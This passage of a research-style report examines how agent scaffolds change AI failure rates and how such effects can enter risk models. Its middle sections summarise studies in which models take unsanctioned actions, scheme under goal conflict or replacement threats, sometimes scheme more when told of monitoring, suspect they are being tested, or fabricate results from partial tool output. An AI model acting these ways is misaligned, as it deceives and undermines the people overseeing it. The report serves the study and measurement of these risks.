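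Six of the 12 factors were "strategic", meaning they should matter to a model that acts to achieve a goal. They included a threat of replacement, human oversight and whether the action would work. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant material and instructions about consulting people. A scaffold supplies the text for several factors, such as goals and instructions in the system prompt, while others, such as a threat of replacement, come from the situation.

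The researchers ran 23 models 628,653 times with random combinations of the factors and fitted this equation:

odds of an unsanctioned action = exp(*b* + *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*₁₂)

Here *b* is a baseline for one model in one scenario, and each *c* is the contribution of one factor. Because these terms are added in an exponent, each factor multiplies the odds by a fixed amount.

Four factors had the largest effects:

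- **Goal instructions:** the system prompt gives the model a goal, such as putting practical results before abstract principles. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary of the study, puts the odds ratio at roughly 1.5.
- **Goal conflict:** the people in the scenario want something that conflicts with the model's goal. The odds ratio was again roughly 1.5, with larger effects in more capable models.
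- **Instructions against misalignment:** the system prompt tells the model not to take actions that people would disapprove of.
- **Independence instructions:** the system prompt encourages the model to act alone or to consult people.

An odds ratio of 1.5 corresponds to a rate rising from 20% to 27%, or from 1% to 1.5%. When goal instructions or goal conflict had a large effect in a particular model and scenario, they increased unsanctioned actions 92% of the time. Few scaffold properties discussed so far have had such consistent effects. Irrelevant material, by contrast, increased unsanctioned actions in Anthropic's models, reduced them in Meta's and had almost no effect on Google's.

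In more capable models, the effects of goal instructions and goal conflict depend heavily on a few debatable scenarios. In one, a user asks an assistant to send an urgent email opposing a purchase, and not sending it counts as unsanctioned. The latest Claude models in the study often asked the user for clarification first, which many employers would consider sensible. When Järviniemi and colleagues excluded the four most ambiguous scenarios, these effects shrank greatly for the more capable half of the models.

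### Relative rates and circular analysis

Järviniemi and colleagues argue that changes in a rate, which they measure with odds ratios, are more informative than the rate itself because they help distinguish between explanations of a model's behavior. If a model resists shutdown in a scenario built to provoke resistance, it may have some tendency toward self-preservation, or the researchers may have found a prompt that could have led it into almost any behavior. Removing the threat of shutdown while keeping everything else the same helps show which explanation is right.

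Absolute rates in such scenarios also depend on how hard the researchers tried to provoke the behavior. The first versions of the UK AISI scenarios typically produced no unsanctioned actions, so the researchers modified them until some appeared.

Researchers risk circular analysis when they use the same condition to select a scenario and then to test it. Suppose they start with a scenario that threatens the model with replacement, and rewrite it until the model misbehaves. They then remove the threat, and the model misbehaves less often. Some decrease was likely whatever the model's motives, because they had kept the rewrites that happened to produce misbehavior with the threat present.

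To reduce this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tested each modification on randomly drawn combinations of factors and randomly chosen models, and aimed for changes that raised the average rate. This only partly solved it, because the draws favored conditions they expected to cause trouble. Goal conflict, for example, was present in 75% of them. They consider the remaining bias minor, but don't claim that their results apply to situations not designed to provoke misbehavior.

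### Scheming rates and a single tool

Scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of the people in charge, appears rare without deliberate provocation. Elstner summarizes a 2026 study by Hopman and colleagues, *Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents*, which placed agents in four realistic settings. The baseline rate was near zero, and the highest was 3%, for Gemini 3 Pro Preview in one setting. Prompt passages written to encourage agency and goal-directedness could produce high rates, but passages from real products' scaffolds rarely did.

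According to Elstner, removing one tool could cut the scheming rate from 59% to 7%, an odds ratio of about 19. This effect is far larger than any in the UK AISI summary, but it comes from a model prompted to misbehave. It suggests that tools can greatly affect how often an agent schemes once something else has made it prone to scheming, but not that removing the tool would make an ordinary agent 19 times safer.

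Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) report much higher rates in *SchemeArena*. They tested five older models in 400 scenarios and classified 22% to 32% of runs as scheming even with no assigned goal, pressure or hints. With an explicit long-term goal, the rate was 74% to 81% in four of the models, so the goal multiplied their odds by somewhere between 6 and 16. One such goal, to establish "persistent access" and make the organization dependent on the agent, comes much closer to requesting misconduct than the UK AISI goals do.

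The selection of scenarios probably exaggerated the effect too. Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one model schemed in it when given the goal and a light hint, and later removed the goal to measure its effect. The rate with a goal was just as high for o1 and Qwen3-8B, which weren't used in the selection, so chance scheming by the other models during selection can't explain the whole effect. But o1 and Qwen3-8B were still tested only on scenarios in which another model had schemed with a goal.

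The baseline of 22% to 32% is doubtful for another reason. A language model judged whether each run was scheming, and Ruan and colleagues compared its judgments with those of human reviewers. Its accuracy and precision were both 83.03%, and it caught every run the reviewers considered scheming. These results are possible only if the judge flagged every run in the comparison. So the comparison doesn't show that the judge can recognize a harmless run, an ability that matters most where scheming is rare.

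In all three studies, telling a model about oversight was an unreliable deterrent. In the UK AISI scenarios, the effect was often small and its direction inconsistent. Elstner reports that more oversight sometimes raised scheming by up to 25%. In SchemeArena, telling agents that people monitored their actions but not their reasoning raised the scheming rate by about 5 percentage points in three models.

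### Comparison with effects on task success

Most of these effects are about as large as those on task success. Map-reduce doubled Opus's odds of a sycophantic answer, and making Qwen search for the bank's policy tripled its odds of a wrong decision. Swapping whole scaffolds often changed the odds of failing a task by similar amounts. The much larger effects came from conditions that removed a rule, such as the compaction that deleted a company policy, or supplied a means of misbehaving, such as the extra tool in the scheming study.

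A small average difference between scaffolds can hide many changes in individual results. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) ran a Qwen model in two scaffolds on 570 cases. The model succeeded only in the first scaffold in 75 cases and only in the second in 59, so 23.5% of outcomes changed, while the overall success rates differed by less than 3 percentage points. Across Gringras's comparisons, 14.8% of answers switched between safe and unsafe.

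However, safety is harder to score than coding. Hidden tests determine whether a coding agent's change passes, but a judge has to decide whether an answer is a refusal. Gringras checked five exploratory findings with a simple keyword search instead of a language model. Relying on the search would have created, reversed or overstated four of them, in one case turning a 3.6-point rise into a 14.2-point fall.

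### From constructed scenarios to deployment

Gringras's benchmarks measure what a model says about bias, facts and opinions. They don't measure whether an agent would delete a database or break into a company's systems, and Gringras did not test dangerous capabilities or deception. A scaffold that makes a model more sycophantic might have no effect on such actions, or might make them less likely.

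The constructed scenarios do measure actions, but their baselines vary too much to represent normal use. GPT-5 took no unsanctioned action in 5,309 runs across ten of the UK AISI scenarios. In the eleventh, where it had to notice an incorrect automated decision while compiling a review, it failed to flag the decision in 30% of runs. Some of these failures may be ordinary mistakes. In a scenario about reviewing transcripts for cheating, many models hadn't read all the transcripts.

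Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. In 30% of the transcripts the researchers checked, Claude Opus 4.5 expressed a belief or suspicion that it was being tested. Their data were too weak to show whether this changed its behaviour.

*Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, a personal post by a member of the UK AISI team, proposes judging this kind of research by how well it predicts behavior in scenarios that researchers held back. An odds ratio that passed this test would be much better evidence for a general effect. *AutoHoney*, a 2026 project, places opportunities for sabotage in real codebases to make the scenarios more realistic. As with tool faults, an operator would still need to know how often such opportunities arise in normal work.

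## Turning scaffold effects into factors in a risk model

To use a scaffold effect from an experiment, a risk analyst needs a rule for applying it to an agent with a different failure rate. SPAR-H contains a suitable rule, although its developers introduced that rule to solve another problem.

### The odds formula in SPAR-H

SPAR-H normally multiplies the nominal error probability *p* by *M*, the product of all the multipliers. Several bad conditions together can push the result above 1, so the method also has a correction formula:

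*p*′ = *pM* / (*p*(*M* − 1) + 1)

The corrected probability of *not* making the error is then

1 − *p*′ = (1 − *p*) / (*p*(*M* − 1) + 1)

Dividing the first equation by the second cancels the denominators:

*p*′ / (1 − *p*′) = *M* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

The correction therefore multiplies the odds of error by *M*. Logistic regression also estimates effects as multipliers on the odds. In the equation that Järviniemi and colleagues fitted to unsanctioned actions, each condition adds *c* to the logarithm of the odds, so exp(*c*) can be used directly as *M*. The effects of several conditions multiply, as in SPAR-H, as long as the conditions don't interact.

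The official documents differ on when to apply the correction. The worksheets in NUREG/CR-6883 require it when three or more conditions are worse than nominal. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) calls for it when the result would otherwise exceed 1. Under the worksheet rule, two bad conditions with multipliers of 10 and 5 raise the error probability of a diagnosis from a nominal 0.01 to 0.5. Adding a third condition with a multiplier of 2 brings in the correction, and the result is 0.503, so the third condition appears almost harmless. Multiplying the odds in every case avoids this problem, giving a probability of 0.34 with two bad conditions and 0.50 with three.

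Whaley and colleagues also warn against counting one influence twice, as can happen when a complex task also leaves too little time. The same problem could arise if an agent's tools return such long outputs that the scaffold has to compact the history early. An analyst who applied one factor for the outputs and another for the compaction would probably count some failures twice.

Whaley and colleagues also suggest a floor of 0.00001 for any single error probability, because below that level, causes the analyst left out start to dominate. Their example is an operator's fatal heart attack, which has a probability of about one in a million per hour for men in their forties. For an agent, the omitted causes might include an unannounced change to the model or a credential that nobody knew about. Multiplying the factors for many good scaffold properties could therefore produce an implausibly low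 failure probability.

Finally, errors may not be independent. In SPAR-H, one error makes another more likely when both come from the same mistaken understanding of the situation. If a summary of an agent's history omits a rule, the agent may break the rule repeatedly, and a second agent that reviews the work from the same summary may not notice. Multiplying the two agents' separate error rates would understate the chance that both fail. *TEAM-SimHRA* argues that human reliability methods have a related gap, because they estimate errors for a single operator and have no built-in way to represent a team.

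### Carrying a factor to a new model

A factor is most useful if it applies to a model that nobody has yet tested in the scaffold. The variances that Bulut estimated from the connected core of SWE-bench Verified show how uncertain such a forecast is:

1. The variance between scaffolds is 0.85, so the standard deviation is 0.92 logits. A scaffold that is one standard deviation worse than the reference multiplies the odds of failure by exp(0.92), or about 2.5, for an average model.
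2. Each pairing of a model and a scaffold also has its own deviation, with a variance of 0.31. A comparison of two scaffolds involves two such deviations, which have a combined variance of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.79.
3. A 95% range extends 1.96 × 0.79 = 1.54 logits in each direction. The factor for a new model could therefore be 4.7 times larger or smaller than the average.
4. Suppose the new model fails on 1% of tasks in the reference scaffold. The forecast for the worse scaffold is about 2.5%, with a range of roughly 0.5% to 11%.

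The table compares this forecast with one based on all the Terminal-Bench 2.0 runs. The last column shows the chance that the new model would do better with the scaffold that is worse on average.

| Data | Average factor | Forecast from 1% | 95% range | Chance of a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, connected core | 2.5 | 2.5% | 0.5–11% | 12% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all runs | 1.6 | 1.6% | 0.7–3.7% | 15% |

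These ranges are too narrow because they treat the variances as exact. In the SWE-bench core, the scaffold term wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.11).

However, the pair variance includes random noise as well as true interaction. If half of it were noise, the SWE-bench range would shrink to about 0.8% to 7%. Some of the variance clearly isn't interaction, because when a submission repeated a model and scaffold already in the data, Bulut's 95% interval contained the new result only 58% of the time. Bulut attributes the shortfall to differences between runs and between versions with the same name. An operator can't ignore the version differences, because a newly installed scaffold may not be the version in the data.

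### What the odds refer to

Bulut's factor applies to the odds of failure on a given task. Its effect on the average failure rate depends on how failures are spread among tasks. If an agent fails on 1% of tasks and all of them are equally difficult, a factor of 2.5 raises the rate to about 2.5%. If nearly all the failures instead come from one task in a hundred, which the agent fails 99% of the time, the factor raises the failure rate on that task to 99.6% and the average only from 1.00% to 1.02%. An analyst should therefore apply the factor separately to groups of easy and difficult tasks, then average the results.

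The factor also describes only one kind of failure, a code change that doesn't pass the project's tests. An agent might pass all the tests and still delete a database. Even among unsanctioned actions, the same condition can change the rates of different models in opposite directions, as irrelevant material did for Anthropic's and Meta's models. A factor for harmful actions has to come from data on harmful actions, which is scarce because such actions are rare.

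### One factor for every agent

The simplest way to represent a scaffold is with one multiplier for all models, just as SPAR-H uses the same multipliers for all operators. An analyst could use it before anyone runs the agent, and could give it a wide range to reflect uncertainty about a new model.

A controlled experiment by Zhang, Xu and colleagues shows where this might work. They ran three models of similar ability on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, twice in each of three configurations. The minimal configuration had no retries, history compression or output checks. The improved one added retries, compression and a basic output check. The full one also had self-checks, repeated-action detection and the ability to return to an earlier checkpoint.

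| Model | Failures, minimal | Failures, improved | Failures, full | Odds ratio, minimal to full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 47.5% | 43.5% | 34.5% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.0% | 41.5% | 36.5% | 1.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48.0% | 41.0% | 39.5% | 1.4 |

A single factor of 1.5 for the minimal configuration would describe all three models reasonably well. With only 100 tasks, the difference between 1.4 and 1.7 could easily come from the choice of tasks. Zhang and colleagues emphasize that models changed order in six of nine comparisons, but three of those changes depend on a gap of half a percentage point.

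Each configuration in this experiment adds safeguards to the one before, which gives them an order that competing products lack. Switching from OpenHands to Pi, for example, hurt one leading model and helped another. Using the same factor for different models is therefore easiest to defend for a missing safeguard that has raised failures in several of them, and hardest to defend for a scaffold's brand.

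Bulut simulated leaderboards with known effects and tried to predict the success rates of untested model-scaffold pairs. The error was about 5 percentage points when the pair-specific deviations had a standard deviation of 0.3 logits, and 14 to 15 points when the standard deviation was 1.0. Testing more of the possible pairs improved the predictions, but adding tasks helped little.

### A separate factor for each model

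An analyst could instead estimate how each scaffold property affects each model. This would account for cases such as Nemotron-3 30B, which needed file tools even though its larger relative did better without them. It also requires much less testing than running every configuration, because the analyst can combine a model's measured factors to make estimates for configurations that nobody has run.

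The experiments are affordable. All 1,800 attempts in Zhang and colleagues' experiment cost $216. But those attempts couldn't reliably distinguish the three models' factors, so using separate values would have added mostly noise. One compromise is a statistical method that starts each new AI model at the common factor and moves its estimate away only as that model's own results accumulate.

Combining separately measured factors also assumes that the components don't interact. In Liu's experiments with prompt components, structured reasoning lowered the same model's score in one combination and raised it in another. Model-specific factors don't remove that problem, and they are no longer useful when the operator replaces the model.

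### Testing the deployed configuration

Direct measurement avoids both assumptions. The operator runs the actual model, scaffold, tools and permissions on representative tasks and counts the failures.

A direct test can be short if failures are common. In Bulut's data, 25 tasks chosen to match an agent's estimated ability predicted its success rate on all 500 tasks to within 3.2 percentage points on average. The raw success rate on 25 random tasks was off by 7.0 points. Matching tasks to ability requires a benchmark whose task difficulties are already known. An error of 3 points is also far too large for an agent that fails on 1% of tasks.

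The SWE-bench forecast, which relies on a transferred factor, is about as informative as 65 direct test runs. When failures are rare, the variance of an estimated log-odds is about 1 divided by the number of failures observed, so the forecast's variance of 0.62 matches that of an estimate based on about 1.6 failures. At the forecast failure rate of 2.5%, an operator would expect that many failures in about 65 runs. Running a few hundred representative tasks would therefore give much better information than the factor.

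If a failure occurs once in 10,000 tasks, observing an average of 1.6 failures would take about 16,000 runs. A transferred factor could then save much of this testing, but only if it applied to rare failures, which the benchmark data don't establish. Direct measurement also can't estimate a change's effect before someone builds it, or identify which part of the scaffold to fix.

For common failures, operators should generally measure the failure rate of the configuration they deploy. Factors are more useful for deciding which configurations to test first and for making rough estimates when testing isn't possible.

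### Where a mixture or a severity term fits better

Tool faults don't fit well into a multiplier because their effect depends on how often they occur. Suppose an agent fails 100 of 10,000 tasks from other causes, and a database query silently returns half its rows in 200 of the other tasks. Kaynar and colleagues found that agents fabricated in about 35% of runs with partial results and 16% with an explicit denial. If those rates apply, the silent fault causes about 70 fabrications, bringing total failures to 170. An explicit error would cause about 32, for a total of 132. The odds ratio between the two cases is 1.3.

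Now suppose the same query fails in 2,000 tasks. The totals are 800 and 420, and the odds ratio is 2.0, although neither the agent nor the tool has changed. It is better to model the faults directly:

P(fabrication) = sum over fault types of P(fault) × P(fabrication given that fault)

The sum includes "no fault" as one of the types. This version also separates how often each fault occurs, which the tool's owner can estimate, from how the agent responds, which the agent's developer can test.

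Permissions need a severity term as well as a probability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define a safety score along these lines:

safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of a violation

The severity weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high. An agent that commits low-severity violations in 8% of tasks therefore scores 0.98, the same as an agent that commits high-severity violations in 2%. The weights also count a high-severity violation as only four times as bad as a low-severity one. In the earlier example of a deleted disk, the loss was $200 or $200,000 depending on the access token, so a risk model should use estimated losses where they are available.

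Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the rest. They recommend a hard constraint against worse safety results. Expected loss is also an average and can hide the same rare catastrophes, so an operator may want an absolute limit on what the agent's credentials can reach.

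### Existing models with tools and permissions

Several recent proposals already include an agent's configuration in a risk calculation. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) adapts the formula that banks use for loans, which multiplies the probability of default by the share of the loan that would be lost and the amount at stake:

expected harm ≈ probability of harmful action × severity × blast radius

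The probability of at least one harmful action depends on the hazard, which is the chance of a harmful action at each step, and it grows with the number of steps between reviews. If the hazard is constant, this growth is slower than proportional. With a hazard of 0.1% per step, the probability is 9.5% over 100 steps and 18.1% over 200. The paper describes the growth as faster than proportional, which would require the hazard to rise during the run, perhaps because compaction removes instructions.

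Permissions count toward the blast radius in this model, even if the agent has never used them. Banks count part of an unused credit line as exposure because the customer may draw on it later, and the paper treats unused permissions the same way. This fits the PocketOS case well, because the production database was at risk as long as the agent could read the file containing the token.

The severity term depends on whether someone detects the damage and can repair it. According to the paper, recovery may be least likely when the damage is greatest, for example because an attacker has suppressed the logs. Suppose half of all incidents cause $1,000 of damage, of which 90% is recoverable, and the other half cause $100,000, of which 10% is recoverable. The average net loss is $45,050. Multiplying the average damage by the average unrecovered share gives only $25,250.

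*Recursive Governance* (2026) combines three scores for agents in finance. Impact ranges from 1 for looking up information to 10 for direct write access to a trading system without human confirmation. Autonomy is 1 if a person approves every action, 3 if a person reviews the logs daily and 5 if nobody reviews individual actions. The third score adds up the agent's registered tools, weighted by severity class.

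An analyst can compute these scores before deployment, but they rest on questionable assumptions. A command-line tool counts as one tool even though it can run almost any program, and a token that an agent finds in a file isn't registered. The lowest autonomy score also assumes approval works, although most of Anthropic's testers let a dangerous command through.

An insurance model, *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), weights each action by how hard it is to reverse:

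| Action | Irreversibility weight |
|---|---|
| Read or search | 0.00 |
| Write to a version-controlled file | 0.10 |
| Delete with a way to restore | 0.70 |
| Send an email or other external message | 0.80 |
| Committed financial transaction | 0.90 |
| Permanent deletion | 1.00 |

The model then adjusts for blast radius, uncertainty, timing and attribution, with weights that vary by industry. Operators are supposed to change the default irreversibility weights when backups or approval procedures make an action easier to reverse. They probably should, because the default weight for a deletion falls only from 1.00 to 0.70 when the data can be restored, while a working backup could prevent nearly all of the loss. A read has no weight because it changes nothing outside the agent. If an agent reads half a table and reports a false total, the model counts no loss until a person or system acts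 on that total.

These proposals mostly use configuration to estimate severity and exposure. Their weights are judgments about what matters, much like the SPAR-H multipliers that have no source in THERP, rather than measurements of how a configuration changes the failure rate. Rabanser and colleagues measure failures using repeated runs, reworded prompts and injected tool faults, but they test only one scaffold per benchmark. Neither approach yet provides a full set of scaffold factors based on failure data.

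### Disclosing the scaffold

An analyst can't apply a published factor without knowing which scaffold produced it. In Bulut's data, the model is undisclosed for 34 of the 166 runs. Bulut also had to remove version numbers from scaffold names to make the runs comparable, so each scaffold effect is an average over different versions. Bulut recommends that leaderboards record the model, scaffold version and number of attempts in a fixed format and keep the result of every attempt.

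Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose a more detailed "Harness Card" to accompany every benchmark result.

| Part of the card | Examples of what to disclose |
|---|---|
| Execution | Sandbox, file and network access, time and step limits |
| Tools | Tool list, parameter schemas, error format, which errors trigger a retry |
| Context | Size limit, compression and retrieval methods, persistent memory |
| Scheduling | Rules for stopping, retrying, delegating and returning to a checkpoint |
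| Observability | Logs, checkpoints and whether someone can audit a failure afterward |
| Verification | Output checks, self-checks and tests |
| Governance | Permissions, handling of secrets and points where a person must approve |

The card covers most of the scaffold properties that have affected failure rates in experiments, including command time limits and history compression, but it allows vague answers. Zhang and colleagues' own example describes the permissions as "Allowlist-oriented tool governance", which doesn't identify any permitted action. A risk analyst would need the list of permitted actions, what each credential can reach, and how often each tool fails.

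*Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model* proposes a template for checking claims that AI systems have solved open mathematical problems. The template separates the model, the scaffold and the "world", which includes the external information available to the system. That distinction would also help in a risk assessment. The PocketOS token was in a file on the user's machine, so even a complete description of the coding agent's scaffold would not have included it.

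Both are academic proposals, not binding standards. Disclosure alone doesn't produce a factor. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing at least two models in two scaffolds, with the tasks and other conditions held constant. This can reveal a large interaction, but four model-scaffold pairs are too few to estimate how much a factor varies among models in general.

### Re-estimating after updates

None of these sources establishes how long a factor remains valid. Hardy and colleagues recommend re-estimating reliability when the set of models changes, and Rabanser and colleagues call for repeated tests to catch gradual declines. Some open-source scaffolds have several releases a week, so a full experiment after each one is rarely practical.

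The number of test runs an operator needs depends largely on the choice of tasks. If the agent normally fails on 1% of tasks, an operator needs about 2,400 runs per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of failure at the usual 5% significance level. If the agent fails on 30% of a harder set, about 140 runs are enough. A small set of hard tasks is therefore a practical check for each release, but it can miss a problem that affects only routine work. Operators should also keep tests for specific hazards, such as whether the agent still obeys a rule after compaction.

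A new model needs a new nominal failure rate, even if the scaffold stays the same. The most direct way to measure it is to run the model in a fixed reference scaffold. The result may also predict roughly how the model compares with others in different scaffolds. Bulut estimated the ability of 25 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from runs in other scaffolds, and these estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with ability in the benchmark's reference scaffold. This supports using a reference scaffold to compare models, but it doesn't establish that an old scaffold factor applies to a new model.

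Other updates call for narrower checks. A change to the compaction prompt requires testing on long tasks that trigger compaction, and a new tool requires testing how the agent chooses among all its tools. If the operator changes a credential, someone should recheck what the new credential can access before the agent runs again. Operators can also pin the model and scaffold versions where the provider allows it, and test updates together on a planned date. If a security update can't wait for that date, they can install it and narrow the agent's permissions until the tests are complete.
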